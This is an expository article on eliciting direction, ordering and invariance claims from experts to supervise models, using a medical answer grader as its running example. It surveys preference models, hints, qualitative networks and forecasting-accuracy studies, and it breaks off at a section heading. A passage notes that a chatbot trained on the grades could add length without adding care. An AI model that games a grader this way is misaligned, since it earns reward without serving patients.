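# Eliciting qualitative structural beliefs from people to supervise models

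## Labels, preferences and structural claims

Supervised machine learning fits a model to information about what its outputs should be, and much of that information comes from people. The most familiar form is the label, a person's statement of the correct output, or a score, for one example. Developers of language models also rely heavily on preferences, where a person picks the better of two outputs. People can also make structural claims, which are qualitative statements about how the correct answer depends on the inputs, each covering many examples. For instance, they can say which way a factor pushes the answer, which of two factors matters more, or which changes should not affect the answer.

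Much of the early work on structural claims comes from outside deep learning. Artificial intelligence researchers built medical planning programs on them in the 1980s, and a small number of neural-network researchers used them in the 1990s and called them "hints". Statisticians have spent decades on the related problem of how to question experts systematically.

For example, a model might read a patient's medical question and a written answer, then grade the answer from 0 to 10. A hospital might use the grades to check a chatbot, or a developer might use them to train one. A clinician who wants to improve the grader could grade some answers by hand or compare them in pairs. The clinician could also make three general claims about grading: adding a correct warning never lowers the grade, a missed emergency matters more than clumsy style, and the patient's name makes no difference.

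### Labels

Write $x$ for a question with its answer, $f(x)$ for the correct grade and $g(x)$ for the grade the model gives. The clinician marks $N$ answers, and training adjusts $g$ to make a loss small. For numerical grades a common loss is the average squared error:

$$E_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(x_n)-f(x_n)\big)^2$$

If the clinician gives an answer 8 and the model gives it 5, the squared difference adds 9 to the sum. A model grade of 7 would add only 1. Labels set the absolute level of the model's grades, so a grader trained on enough of them can tell a good answer from one that is only less bad than another. However, each label covers a single answer and doesn't include the clinician's reasons for the grade.

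### Preferences

People can often compare outputs more easily and reliably than they can score them, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern use of comparisons to two groups who independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. They aimed to infer the objective from qualitative choices between behaviours, without numerical rewards.

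The standard way to turn choices into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output $y$ to a question $q$ has a hidden score $r(y,q)$, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(y_1,q)-r(y_2,q)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With no gap the chance is 0.5. A gap of 1 makes it 0.73, and a gap of 2 makes it 0.88.

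Nobody observes the scores, so developers train a neural network to produce them. This network is the reward model: it scores outputs as people would, and developers then use its scores to train another model. For each pair in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w,q)-r(y_l,q)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the network's reward for the winner is 1 higher than its reward for the loser, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that minimizing this loss amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward modelling with pairwise preferences.

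The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves its probabilities unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two answers about chest pain correctly without indicating whether either is safe to send. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, the probability depends only on the difference in that number, and choices are independent across pairs and do not depend on who is choosing. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

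Even when every assumption holds, a single comparison can't establish which feature made a person prefer an answer. Suppose answer A tells the patient to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm, is twice as long as answer B, and opens with the patient's name. Answer B has none of these features. The clinician prefers A because of the warning. Suppose also that the reward model adds up separate contributions for the warning, the length and the name. Contributions of 2, 0 and 0 put A ahead by 2, but so do 0, 2 and 0, or 0.5, 0.5 and 1. All of these versions predict the clinician's choice with probability 0.88 and have the same loss of 0.13, because the comparison gives only one equation for three unknowns.

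More comparisons help if the features vary separately, but they help much less if answers with warnings are nearly always longer, because the dataset then fits a preference for length almost as well as a preference for warnings. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar problem in hand-designed rewards, where a system earns credit for behaviour that usually accompanies the true objective but has no value in itself. Labels don't solve this, since a grade of 8 for answer A doesn't separate the three contributions either. The clinician could give the reason in one sentence, but neither labels nor comparisons have a place to record it.

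### Direction, ordering and invariance claims

A direction claim is a structural claim that raising one factor raises (or lowers) the answer. Let $x^{+w}$ be the answer $x$ with a correct warning added and everything else left as it was. The clinician's claim about warnings is then

$$f(x^{+w}) \ge f(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Mathematicians call this property monotonicity: the function never falls as one input increases (for uncertain outcomes the definition has to compare whole probability distributions).

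An ordering claim ranks factors, categories or treatments by their effect. Let $x^{-e}$ be a good answer altered so that it misses an emergency, and $x^{-s}$ the same answer rewritten in clumsy prose. The claim that the emergency matters more is

$$f(x)-f(x^{-e}) > f(x)-f(x^{-s}) \quad \text{for every good answer } x \text{ to a question about an emergency}$$

The ordering claim ranks danger as a worse fault than clumsiness wherever the two occur. A preference for the clumsy answer over the dangerous one can look similar, but it covers only one pair of outputs.

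An invariance claim states that a given change to the input should leave the answer unchanged. If $x'$ differs from $x$ only in the patient's name, then

$$f(x') = f(x)$$

One structural claim can provide a lot of supervision. With 1,000 stored answers and 50 names, the clinician's one-sentence claim about names yields more than a million equalities between pairs of inputs. But a mistaken claim is wrong everywhere it applies, whereas a mistaken label affects only one answer.

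Structural claims also leave much about a grader unspecified. A grader that gives every answer a 5 satisfies the claims about warnings and names. The ordering claim rules out that grader but doesn't specify how much worse a missed emergency is. It therefore makes sense to use claims alongside labels or preferences. The earliest general method for doing so treated labels and claims as the same kind of thing.

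That method comes from Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*. A hint, in this sense, is any property that the target function is known to have. Formally it is a set of functions that includes the target, and there must be a test that the target passes and that one can also apply to other functions. Abu-Mostafa gives each hint its own error measure on concrete pairs of inputs. For an invariance hint the error is

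$$\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)^2$$

For a monotonicity hint, which asserts that $f(x)\le f(x')$, the error is $(g(x)-g(x'))^2$ when $g(x)>g(x')$ and zero otherwise. If the grader gives an answer 7 without the warning and 6 with it, the error is 1. If the grade rises to 8 with the warning, the error is zero. Labelled examples are treated as one more hint, with squared error $E_0$, and training tries to make all the errors small together.

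The pairs need no marking, because the analyst can take any unmarked answer, add a warning, and check which way the grade moves. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) tried this approach on a credit-card application task and a medical diagnosis problem, and reported statistically significant improvements in performance. The method assumes that the hints are true, as Abu-Mostafa's definition requires, but when the hints are claims that come from people, their truth is in doubt.

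### Signs before numbers

A few years before the work on hints, Michael Wellman had put direction claims at the centre of a different kind of model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables with arrows for direct influence, and behind each variable stands a table of probabilities, one row for every combination of the variables that point to it. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities. Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks, which *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990) introduced to a wide readership, replace the table with a sign on each arrow, so ten signs do. Wellman's early paper *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (online since 2013) defines a positive influence of $A$ on $B$ by

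$$\Pr(B \mid A, x) \ge \Pr(B \mid \text{not } A, x) \quad \text{for every setting } x \text{ of the other variables}$$

which has the same shape as the claim about warnings.

The paper analyzes a medical decision without using numbers. A patient may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but may have side effects, while a test gives some indication of the disease but carries some risk. Combining the choice to test or not with every rule for treating gives eight strategies. Using only the direction of each effect, Wellman rules out five, including "test, then treat whatever the result". Choosing among the remaining three requires magnitudes: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat if the result is positive.

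Signs multiply along a chain, so a positive influence followed by a negative one is negative. When two parallel paths have opposite signs, the combined sign is ambiguous, written "?". In the example, the treatment helps through the cure and harms through the side effects, so signs alone can't determine its net effect. A grader built on direction claims would have the same problem whenever one edit to an answer adds a correct warning but also makes the prose worse. An ordering claim can resolve some of those cases.

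The algebra of these networks treats influence as symmetric, so if $A$ raises $B$, then $B$ raises $A$. This holds for yes-or-no variables but can fail for variables with more values. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Storror Carter, 2022) showed that many published inferences are mathematically untrue as a result. Conclusions drawn from the signs a person states can therefore be wrong even when the signs are correct.

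Wellman (1988) used a medical example in the MIT thesis *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* to explain why to build on signs rather than magnitudes. We can be far more sure that more severe disease is less desirable than of any estimate of how much less desirable it is. The claim also holds for patients of all ages and sizes, while the magnitudes vary from patient to patient.

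Druzdzel and van der Gaag came to a similar view from building networks with experts. In *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (1995, online since 2013), they wrote that experts are uncomfortable when asked for exact numbers but state qualitative information "with conviction and clarity". They therefore accepted whatever the expert was willing to say and turned it into equations and inequalities. In a small network about HIV, the claim that sharing needles makes infection more likely becomes four inequalities, one for each combination of the other two risk variables. In a separate demonstration, they used four pieces of information, including the ordering claim that infection is more probable given needle sharing than given sexual intercourse. They then drew random probability distributions and kept 10,000 that fitted all four. The information allowed any value between 0 and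 1 for one of the probabilities they wanted, but the sample still showed which values were more likely, assuming that all distributions were equally likely to begin with.

*From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2002, online since 2013) repeats that experts need considerably less effort to provide signs than numbers. Feelders and van der Gaag add, in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences* (2005, online since 2012), that qualitative knowledge tends to be more robust than numerical assessments. These are mostly reports of experience, with references to earlier work by the same small community.

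*Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2010), a field study, gives the view some firmer support. The researchers asked 38 pig experts in six European countries for probabilities connected with classical swine fever. The experts' estimates of the probability that an infected pig with no other illness would show tear marks ranged from 0.15 to 0.95. The order of their answers was much more consistent. Of 29 complete sets of four related probabilities, 18 (62%) followed the order the researchers expected, compared with about one in 24 if the order were random. For a simpler pair of probabilities, 28 of 29 followed the expected order, compared with one in two by chance.

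The researchers derived the expected order from common veterinary knowledge, so the study tests agreement with that knowledge rather than with measured frequencies in pigs. They also asked for numbers or verbal ratings and inferred the order from the answers. Because no participant stated a direction outright, the study cannot show that stating one is easier.

### Prior elicitation

Statisticians have the most developed procedures for questioning experts. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over a model's unknown quantities, and updates it with data. Prior elicitation is structured questioning that turns what people know into a prior. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a broad survey, dates the field to the 1960s. An analyst questions a respondent and turns the answers into something a model can use. A respondent with recognised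 knowledge of the domain is called an expert. Some software does part of the analyst's work.

The paper *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) describes a software package for this purpose and, following an older review, divides the work into four stages: set-up, elicitation, fitting and checking. In a statistical version of the medical grader, for example, a correct warning could change the grade by some fixed amount.

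1. In the set-up, the analyst finds suitable clinicians and decides what to ask them.
2. In the elicitation, a clinician says that the change is as likely to be above 1 point as below it, and puts the middle half of the probability between 0.5 and 1.5.
3. In the fitting, the analyst looks for a distribution that matches. A bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.74 does.
4. In the checking, the analyst goes back to the clinician with what the curve implies, including a chance of about 9% that a correct warning *lowers* the grade.

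A clinician who believes that a correct warning never lowers the grade will object at this last stage, and the analyst will have to refit with a distribution that excludes negative values. The clinician answered the questions honestly, but nobody had asked whether a correct warning could lower the grade.

The analyst also has to choose between asking about the model's parameters and asking about observable outcomes. They can ask how large the warning effect is, which is a parameter, or what grade a given answer would get with and without the warning, which are outcomes. Part of the literature calls questions about parameters "structural elicitation" and questions about outcomes "predictive elicitation". "Structural" there refers to the model's parameters and is unrelated to structural claims.

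Bockting and Bürkner describe a trade-off between asking experts about parameters and asking them about outcomes. Information about parameters can constrain the prior tightly, but domain experts often cannot interpret the parameters. They understand questions about outcomes well, but their answers may be equally consistent with several quite different priors. Bockting and Bürkner advise repeating the fit from different starting points and going through the resulting priors with the expert.

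Questions about a neural network mostly have to concern its outputs rather than its parameters. Mikkola and colleagues use these networks as the extreme case, because they have thousands of parameters with no individual meaning, and a clinician can have no opinion about a single weight. Claims about direction still carry over to neural networks rather well. In a simple linear model, the claim that adding a warning never lowers the grade means that one coefficient is not negative. A neural network has no such coefficient, but the claim still makes sense as an inequality between two grades, and anyone can test it by adding a warning and comparing the outputs.

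Mikkola and colleagues still judged that prior elicitation was little used, for three reasons they considered about equally important. The technical reason is that nobody knows how to design accurate, efficient methods that work for arbitrary models; much of the research covers one model family or one parameter at a time. The practical reason is that few tools fit into the software people already use for modelling, and evaluating any method on experts doing real work has a high cost. The societal reason, as they call it, is a shortage of convincing success stories that might attract researchers and money. These reasons reinforce one another, since a prominent success would need good tools, and good tools need the funding that a success would bring. The judgment is more informed opinion than measurement, because Mikkola and colleagues knew of no systematic study of the question and relied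 on the literature and their contact with people who use statistical software.

The survey also notes that most people cannot express what they know as probabilities. They will give probabilities if asked, but may not have thought about them deeply. One alternative is to let experts choose among pictures of hypothetical data, an approach that *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) traces through earlier work. Another is to ask for directions and orderings.

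Later work suggests the situation has changed slowly. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a systematic review of elicitation in clinical trials, still finds a lack of practical tools and standard protocols for routine use, particularly for rare diseases. *PriorWeaver* (2025), which compares existing tools before presenting a new one, reports that they typically require respondents to answer questions about parameters, express their answers as probabilities and work without feedback. They mainly serve people already trained in Bayesian statistics, which leaves out most clinicians.

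## How accurate people are about directions and orderings

The pig study checked experts' answers only against common veterinary knowledge. Forecasts of social science experiments provide a harder test. Researchers try several treatments, such as different payments or messages, on large groups of people and measure the effect of each. Other people forecast the effects without seeing the results. Comparing the forecasts with the results shows whether forecasters know which treatments work better, and whether they know this better than they know the size of each effect.

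### Forecasting a button-pressing experiment

The most detailed study of this kind is DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016). Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. They were split into 18 treatments of about 550 workers each, with instructions that differed in essentially one paragraph. Some treatments paid workers a bonus for their points, while others used motivators such as donations to charity or comparisons with other workers.

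The researchers then asked 208 academic experts, including economists and psychologists, to forecast the average score in 15 of the treatments. They showed the experts the results of the other three (no bonus, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points) and offered larger prizes for forecasts with smaller squared errors. They also collected forecasts from 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers.

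DellaVigna and Pope worked out each person's ranking of the treatments from their numerical forecasts, rather than asking for it directly. They compared it with the true ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Individuals averaged about 0.4, and the experts did no better than the undergraduates, MBA students or online workers. Rankings based on a group's average forecast were much more accurate, with correlations of 0.83 for the experts, 0.71 for the MBA students and 0.95 for the online workers.

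An ordering claim often concerns a single pair, so the share of pairs a person orders correctly is a more useful measure than these figures. If forecasts and results roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that a person orders about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 80% of pairs, and 0.95 to about 90%. A single respondent would therefore get about one pair in three wrong, which is a high error rate when each claim covers thousands of examples.

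The experts predicted the size of the scores much more accurately than the online workers did. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and the average of their forecasts missed by 93, or about 5% of a typical score. A quarter of the online workers underestimated the average score across the 15 treatments by at least 200 points, which almost no expert did.

Academics who were full professors, were highly cited or had written about a treatment's topic were no better than the rest at forecasting sizes or ranks. But the academics' average forecast put all six treatments that offered no private payment in the right order. A random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of being right.

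DellaVigna and Pope connect the result to older psychological work suggesting that people struggle with absolute judgments and are better at relative ones. Miller argued in 1962 that limits on memory make people rely on comparisons, and Laming argued in 1984 that they do so especially when they estimate a series of magnitudes. The forecasts fit this view, but they don't show how well people would rank treatments if asked to. People might do better without producing numbers, or they might think less carefully about each treatment.

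### Why a shared error leaves the order intact

The online workers could be so wrong about the scores and so right about the order because much of their error was the same for every treatment. Let $\theta_j$ be the true effect of treatment $j$ compared with no treatment. A forecaster's estimate of it is

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + b + e_j$$

where $b$ is an error that the forecaster makes about all the treatments alike, and $e_j$ is an error about treatment $j$ in particular. When the forecaster compares two treatments, $b$ cancels:

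$$\hat\theta_j - \hat\theta_k = \theta_j - \theta_k + e_j - e_k$$

Suppose workers score 1,850 points without any treatment, and three treatments raise the score to 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100. A forecaster who predicts 1,700, 1,800 and 1,900 underestimates every score by 200 points but still ranks the treatments correctly.

The forecasts are less accurate about directions. If the forecaster knows that the untreated score is 1,850, these forecasts imply that the first two treatments reduce effort, when both increase it. A direction claim compares a treatment with no treatment, so it depends on the sign of $\theta_j + b + e_j$, where $b$ does not cancel. Ordering claims among treatments are therefore safer than direction claims when respondents share a general optimism or pessimism about treatments.

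Exaggerating the size of effects does less harm. A forecaster who believes that every effect is three times its true size still gets the signs and the order right. For example, the experts in the button-pressing study correctly predicted that paying workers two weeks late would reduce effort, but they expected a drop of 71 points when the actual drop was 25.

*Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) collected laypeople's estimates of the chance that each of 89 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Only 36 did. The average estimate was above 50% for all 89, so counting every average above 50% as a "yes" gave the right answer for only 40% of the findings. An error that people share can likewise put their average estimate of an effect on the wrong side of zero, which makes the direction claim wrong.

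### Optimism and simple models

When forecasters share an error about a treatment, they have usually overestimated its effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analyzed 53,298 forecasts for all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects were larger.

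Forecasters can remain too optimistic even after seeing contrary evidence. In a trial in Pakistan, provincial politicians recorded messages that went out to voters by automated telephone call, and researchers found that the calls had no effect on voters' opinions of the politician or the government. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts of the results by 280 academics and policy researchers. Their average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. The researchers later told the forecasters that a pilot had also found no effect and let them revise. People who claimed no expertise in the area lowered their forecasts as expected, but self-declared experts resisted lowering theirs.

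Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists with those of very crude rules across five studies. Three of the studies concerned nudges, low-cost prompts meant to change behaviour. In all three, a rule that predicted zero effect for every nudge was more accurate than the scientists. In one, the scientists expected the average nudge to add 2.5 gym visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. In another, they expected text messages to raise vaccination by 4.5 people per hundred, but the actual increase was 2.1. A long line of work, including Robyn Dawes's, has also found that simple models match expert judgment.

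These results count against asking people for magnitudes, but they leave open how much the scientists knew about directions and orderings. In the gym and vaccination studies, the scientists were right that the average nudge helped. A rule that always predicts zero gives no direction or ordering. Bowen scored forecasts by squared error, which penalizes a shared error heavily. In the gym study, the average overestimate was 2.32 visits, and its square accounts for about nine-tenths of the scientists' squared error. For vaccinations, the share is about a tenth. The rest mixes disagreement among the scientists with mistakes about particular messages, so we can't tell from it how well they ranked the messages.

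The button-pressing study was also among Bowen's five. The crude rule there assumed that workers care only about their own bonus, and it drew straight lines between the three known results. The economists' forecasts had almost the same squared error as the rule. But the rule predicts the same score for all six treatments without private payment, while the experts' average forecast put those six in exactly the right order. A comparison of squared errors gives little weight to that knowledge.

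Optimism is a more direct problem for invariance claims than for direction claims. When a treatment does nothing, the correct claim is that it makes no difference, and these forecasters seldom expected that. A direction claim says only that the answer never falls, so it can be true even when the person making it is too optimistic. For example, a clinician who wrongly believes that a polite opening improves an answer can still truthfully say that it never lowers the correct grade. But if the developer then trains the model to reward politeness, the developer is relying on a stronger claim than the clinician's knowledge supports.

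### What makes an order easy or hard to predict

People seem to know very little about how campaign messages rank in persuasiveness. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They then collected predictions from 21,247 laypeople and 1,524 practitioners, who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). Both groups did barely better than chance. The laypeople also overestimated the effects, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. Even very experienced practitioners and self-identified issue experts did no better.

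One likely reason is that the messages differed little in their effects. Suppose a forecaster's errors about two treatments are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true effects differ by $\Delta$. The chance of ordering them correctly is

$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. With $\sigma$ at 100 points, a true difference of 100 points gives a 76% chance of the right order. A difference of 10 points gives 53%, little better than tossing a coin. Averaging the forecasts of 25 people with independent errors makes the first comparison nearly certain but raises the second only to 64%.

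Small differences are hard for the researchers to measure too. Broockman and colleagues had about 390 observations per message, which gives each average a margin of error of about 0.1 standard deviations of opinion either way. Nobody could reliably predict the measured order of messages whose true effects differ by less than that. DellaVigna and Pope had a similar number of workers per treatment, but their treatments' average scores were hundreds of points apart.

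In a study of messages promoting face masks, people predicted large differences much better than small ones. For *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats. Most of the true effects were indistinguishable from zero, and across the 56 effects, the average forecasts had a correlation of −0.03 with the results. The same people also forecast the attitudes and behaviour of Republicans and Democrats who saw only a neutral control message. These outcomes differed more from one another, and the correlation was 0.82.

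The forecasters did well on the levels and badly on the effects. This doesn't contradict the idea that people are better at relative than absolute judgments, because a correlation across levels also measures relative accuracy. Forecasters score higher on it if they know, for instance, that Democrats were keener on masks than Republicans. These forecasters could rank things that differed a lot, but they failed when the differences were tiny.

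People can still get the direction wrong when differences are large, though. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed in wallets that they said were lost. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The real figures were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists' forecast for the $94 wallets was exactly right, but they missed that more money makes people more likely to return a wallet. When most respondents share a wrong belief like this, averaging their answers only makes the wrong claim look well supported.

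Evans and colleagues also gathered 104 papers containing forecasts by more than 41,000 people and checked how often the forecasts picked the better of two policies. Some ways of pooling the forecasts beat random guessing. This test comes close to scoring claims about orderings, though the orderings were again derived from numerical forecasts.

Feedback probably makes forecasters more accurate, but the evidence is thin. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast trends such as political polarization and life satisfaction. In the first, the scientists beat all three simple statistical rules in only one of 12 areas, and on average they did no better than a crowd of laypeople. In the second, six months later, they had new data and feedback on their earlier performance, and they beat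 the rules in five areas. The two tournaments aren't directly comparable, because some of the teams were different and the first began early in the COVID-19 pandemic. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone doesn't seem to be enough.

Familiarity with a subject predicts accuracy even less consistently. The Forecasting Collaborative's scientists were more accurate in areas where they had scientific expertise, but DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and the campaign practitioners couldn't pick the better messages despite plenty of experience. Campaigns rarely run a controlled test of each message, so someone can work in politics for decades without learning which messages worked.

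For the medical grader, all this suggests that clinicians' claims are more trustworthy when they concern factors with large effects whose consequences clinicians have seen for themselves. An analyst could put some trust in a clinician's claim that missing an emergency harms patients more than clumsy prose does, but a clinician's ranking of five polite opening sentences by their effect on patients would deserve very little trust.

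### Asking for directions outright

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing structural claims as people would state them. The researchers asked 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students what predicts whether an academic paper discusses racial or gender inequality. Participants chose the factors they thought most important, such as the estimated share of women among the authors, and said which way each one worked. The researchers compared these answers with patterns that a statistical analysis found in a large collection of papers. They scored the match from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for perfect agreement, with 0 for chance.

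Participants' scores averaged 0.41 for racial inequality and 0.58 for gender inequality, and pooling everyone's answers raised them to 0.58 and 0.73. Professors did about as well as doctoral students. People knew much more than nothing about single factors and their directions, but the score combines the choice of factors with their signs, so it doesn't give the share of directions people got right. The statistical patterns are also associations, and a factor can be associated with an outcome without causing it.

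People did much worse on interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In the grader, for example, a warning might matter more when the question concerns chest pain than when it concerns a rash. Individuals averaged 0.13 on interactions for racial inequality and were close to chance for gender inequality. Many correctly chose the interaction between the share of female authors and publication in a social science journal as one that mattered, but 82% of those who chose it in the racial task and everyone who chose it in the gender task gave it the wrong sign. They expected the two factors to strengthen each other, but the data showed the opposite.

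People can make a plain direction claim without knowing the sign of an interaction. The clinician doesn't need to know when a correct warning helps most to say that it never lowers the grade. But the claim assumes that no interaction is strong enough to reverse the effect, and this experiment gives some reason to doubt that people would notice such an interaction.

A respondent's score on directions is informative only if it beats the score from always predicting that a treatment will succeed. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, plotted the results of recent economics studies with every outcome arranged so that an increase was good, and relatively few effects were negative. Someone who knew only what a treatment's designers hoped for could therefore get most of the signs right by always predicting success.

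### Confidence in numbers and in signs

People tend to be overconfident when they give ranges for unknown numbers. In a 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. If the students' confidence had matched their success rate, about 2% of the true values would have fallen outside the ranges, but roughly 40% did. Feedback brought this down to around 20%, still ten times what their stated confidence implied.

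A direction claim is either up or down, so questions with two options are a closer comparison. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave ranges. This is encouraging for structural claims, but the questions were about general knowledge. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of treatment effects, in which people say which way each effect goes and how sure they are, and researchers count how many of the answers given with 90% confidence were right.

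The nearest evidence on whether more confident people are more accurate is discouraging. DellaVigna and Pope asked each forecaster how many of their 15 forecasts would fall within 100 points of the truth. Among PhD students, MBA students and online workers, more confident people predicted the scores more accurately. But confidence was almost unrelated to how well they ranked the treatments, perhaps because the question was about scores, not ranks. In the larger set of forecasts that DellaVigna and Vivalt analyzed, more confident people were less accurate, and the Social Science Prediction Platform now tells researchers to treat high confidence as a warning sign.

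These findings suggest that an expert's conviction is not a good reason for an analyst to give a claim extra weight. Past accuracy is a better guide. In the button-pressing study, people who were accurate about one treatment tended to be accurate about the others, though the link was weaker for rankings. Roger Cooke's method relies on the same idea and scores experts on seed questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

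### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now answer many of these questions about as well as people. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 469 effects from 70 survey experiments and found it about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. GPT-4 also overestimated effect sizes, as people do. For a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions, Woike and co-authors found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

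Newer models do well on magnitudes too. Vivalt gave several models the published plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that predicted the average effect found in the other papers. The models' 80% ranges contained the true result about 80% of the time, so they were far better calibrated than Alpert and Raiffa's students. But Vivalt did not ask people the same questions.

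Li and colleagues compared the scientists directly with 25 language models. For single factors, the average model matched the average scientist on racial inequality and did slightly better on gender inequality. It also scored 0.40 on the interactions for racial inequality, about three times the human score. The scientists did better when the researchers pooled answers. They scored 0.58 on single factors for racial inequality, against 0.48 for the models, because the scientists' answers differed more from one another and their errors partly cancelled. Both groups made the same mistake about female authors and social science journals.

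A developer who needs to know the direction of effects in a well-studied area might therefore ask a language model first, then have a varied group of people check the answers. This argument doesn't apply to claims about what people want.

### Facts and values

All of these studies test beliefs about facts that an experiment can settle. Some structural claims are of this kind, such as the claim that a warning makes patients more likely to call an ambulance. A clinician could be as wrong about that as campaign professionals were about messages.

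Other claims express what someone values. A hospital may decide that missing an emergency should lower an answer's grade more than any fault of style. No trial could show this to be false, because the hospital is setting the standard it wants the model to grade by. Forecasters' poor record is therefore no reason to overrule it. But setting the standard doesn't make the hospital right about which answers patients will understand.

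Many claims mix preferences with factual beliefs. A clinician who says that longer answers deserve lower grades may simply prefer short answers, or may believe that patients stop reading long ones. If the reason is that patients stop reading, a trial could prove the clinician wrong, and the claim about length should then be dropped, even though the clinician still wants patients to understand the answers. An analyst can find out which reason applies by asking whether the clinician would still want shorter answers if patients read the long ones to the end.

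## Wording a question so that the answer has one meaning

Suppose an analyst asks a clinician whether longer answers deserve higher grades. The clinician might recall answers they have graded and say yes, because careful writers tend to write more and also remember to include the warnings. Or they might imagine padding one answer with extra sentences and say no. Both replies are correct, but they answer different questions. If the analyst records only "length: up" or "length: down", nobody can tell later which question the clinician had in mind.

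### What "raises" can mean

Write $X$ for the factor and $Y$ for a good outcome. "Does $X$ raise $Y$?" can be a question about the overall association, which compares cases with $X$ to cases without it, whatever else differs between them:

$$\Pr(Y \mid X) > \Pr(Y \mid \text{not } X)$$

The all-else-equal reading compares only cases that match on every other factor in the analyst's list. Wellman defines a positive influence this way, and Feelders and van der Gaag use the same definition. The answer can change if the analyst adds or removes a factor.

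Both readings are about prediction. They describe what someone should expect after learning that $X$ is present. A causal claim describes what would happen if someone made $X$ present, which researchers write with the word "do":

$$\Pr(Y \mid do(X)) > \Pr(Y \mid do(\text{not } X))$$

A high temperature predicts an infection, for instance, but warming a patient in a hot bath doesn't cause one.

The literature on qualitative networks does not always distinguish observation from causation. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) explains an influence as the effect of "observing" a value. *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge in the Learning of Conditional Probabilities of Bayesian Networks* (2013) explains it as an increase in one variable that "causes" an increase in another, but formally defines it using only probabilities. An expert given one explanation could reasonably choose a different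 sign from an expert given the other.

For the medical grader, the right reading of the question depends on what the hospital does with the grades. A grader that only sorts finished answers can treat length as a sign of care. But if a developer trains a chatbot on the grades, the chatbot can add length without adding care, and length will stop being a reliable sign. The developer therefore needs to know what effect changing the length has.

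### The kidney-stone reversal

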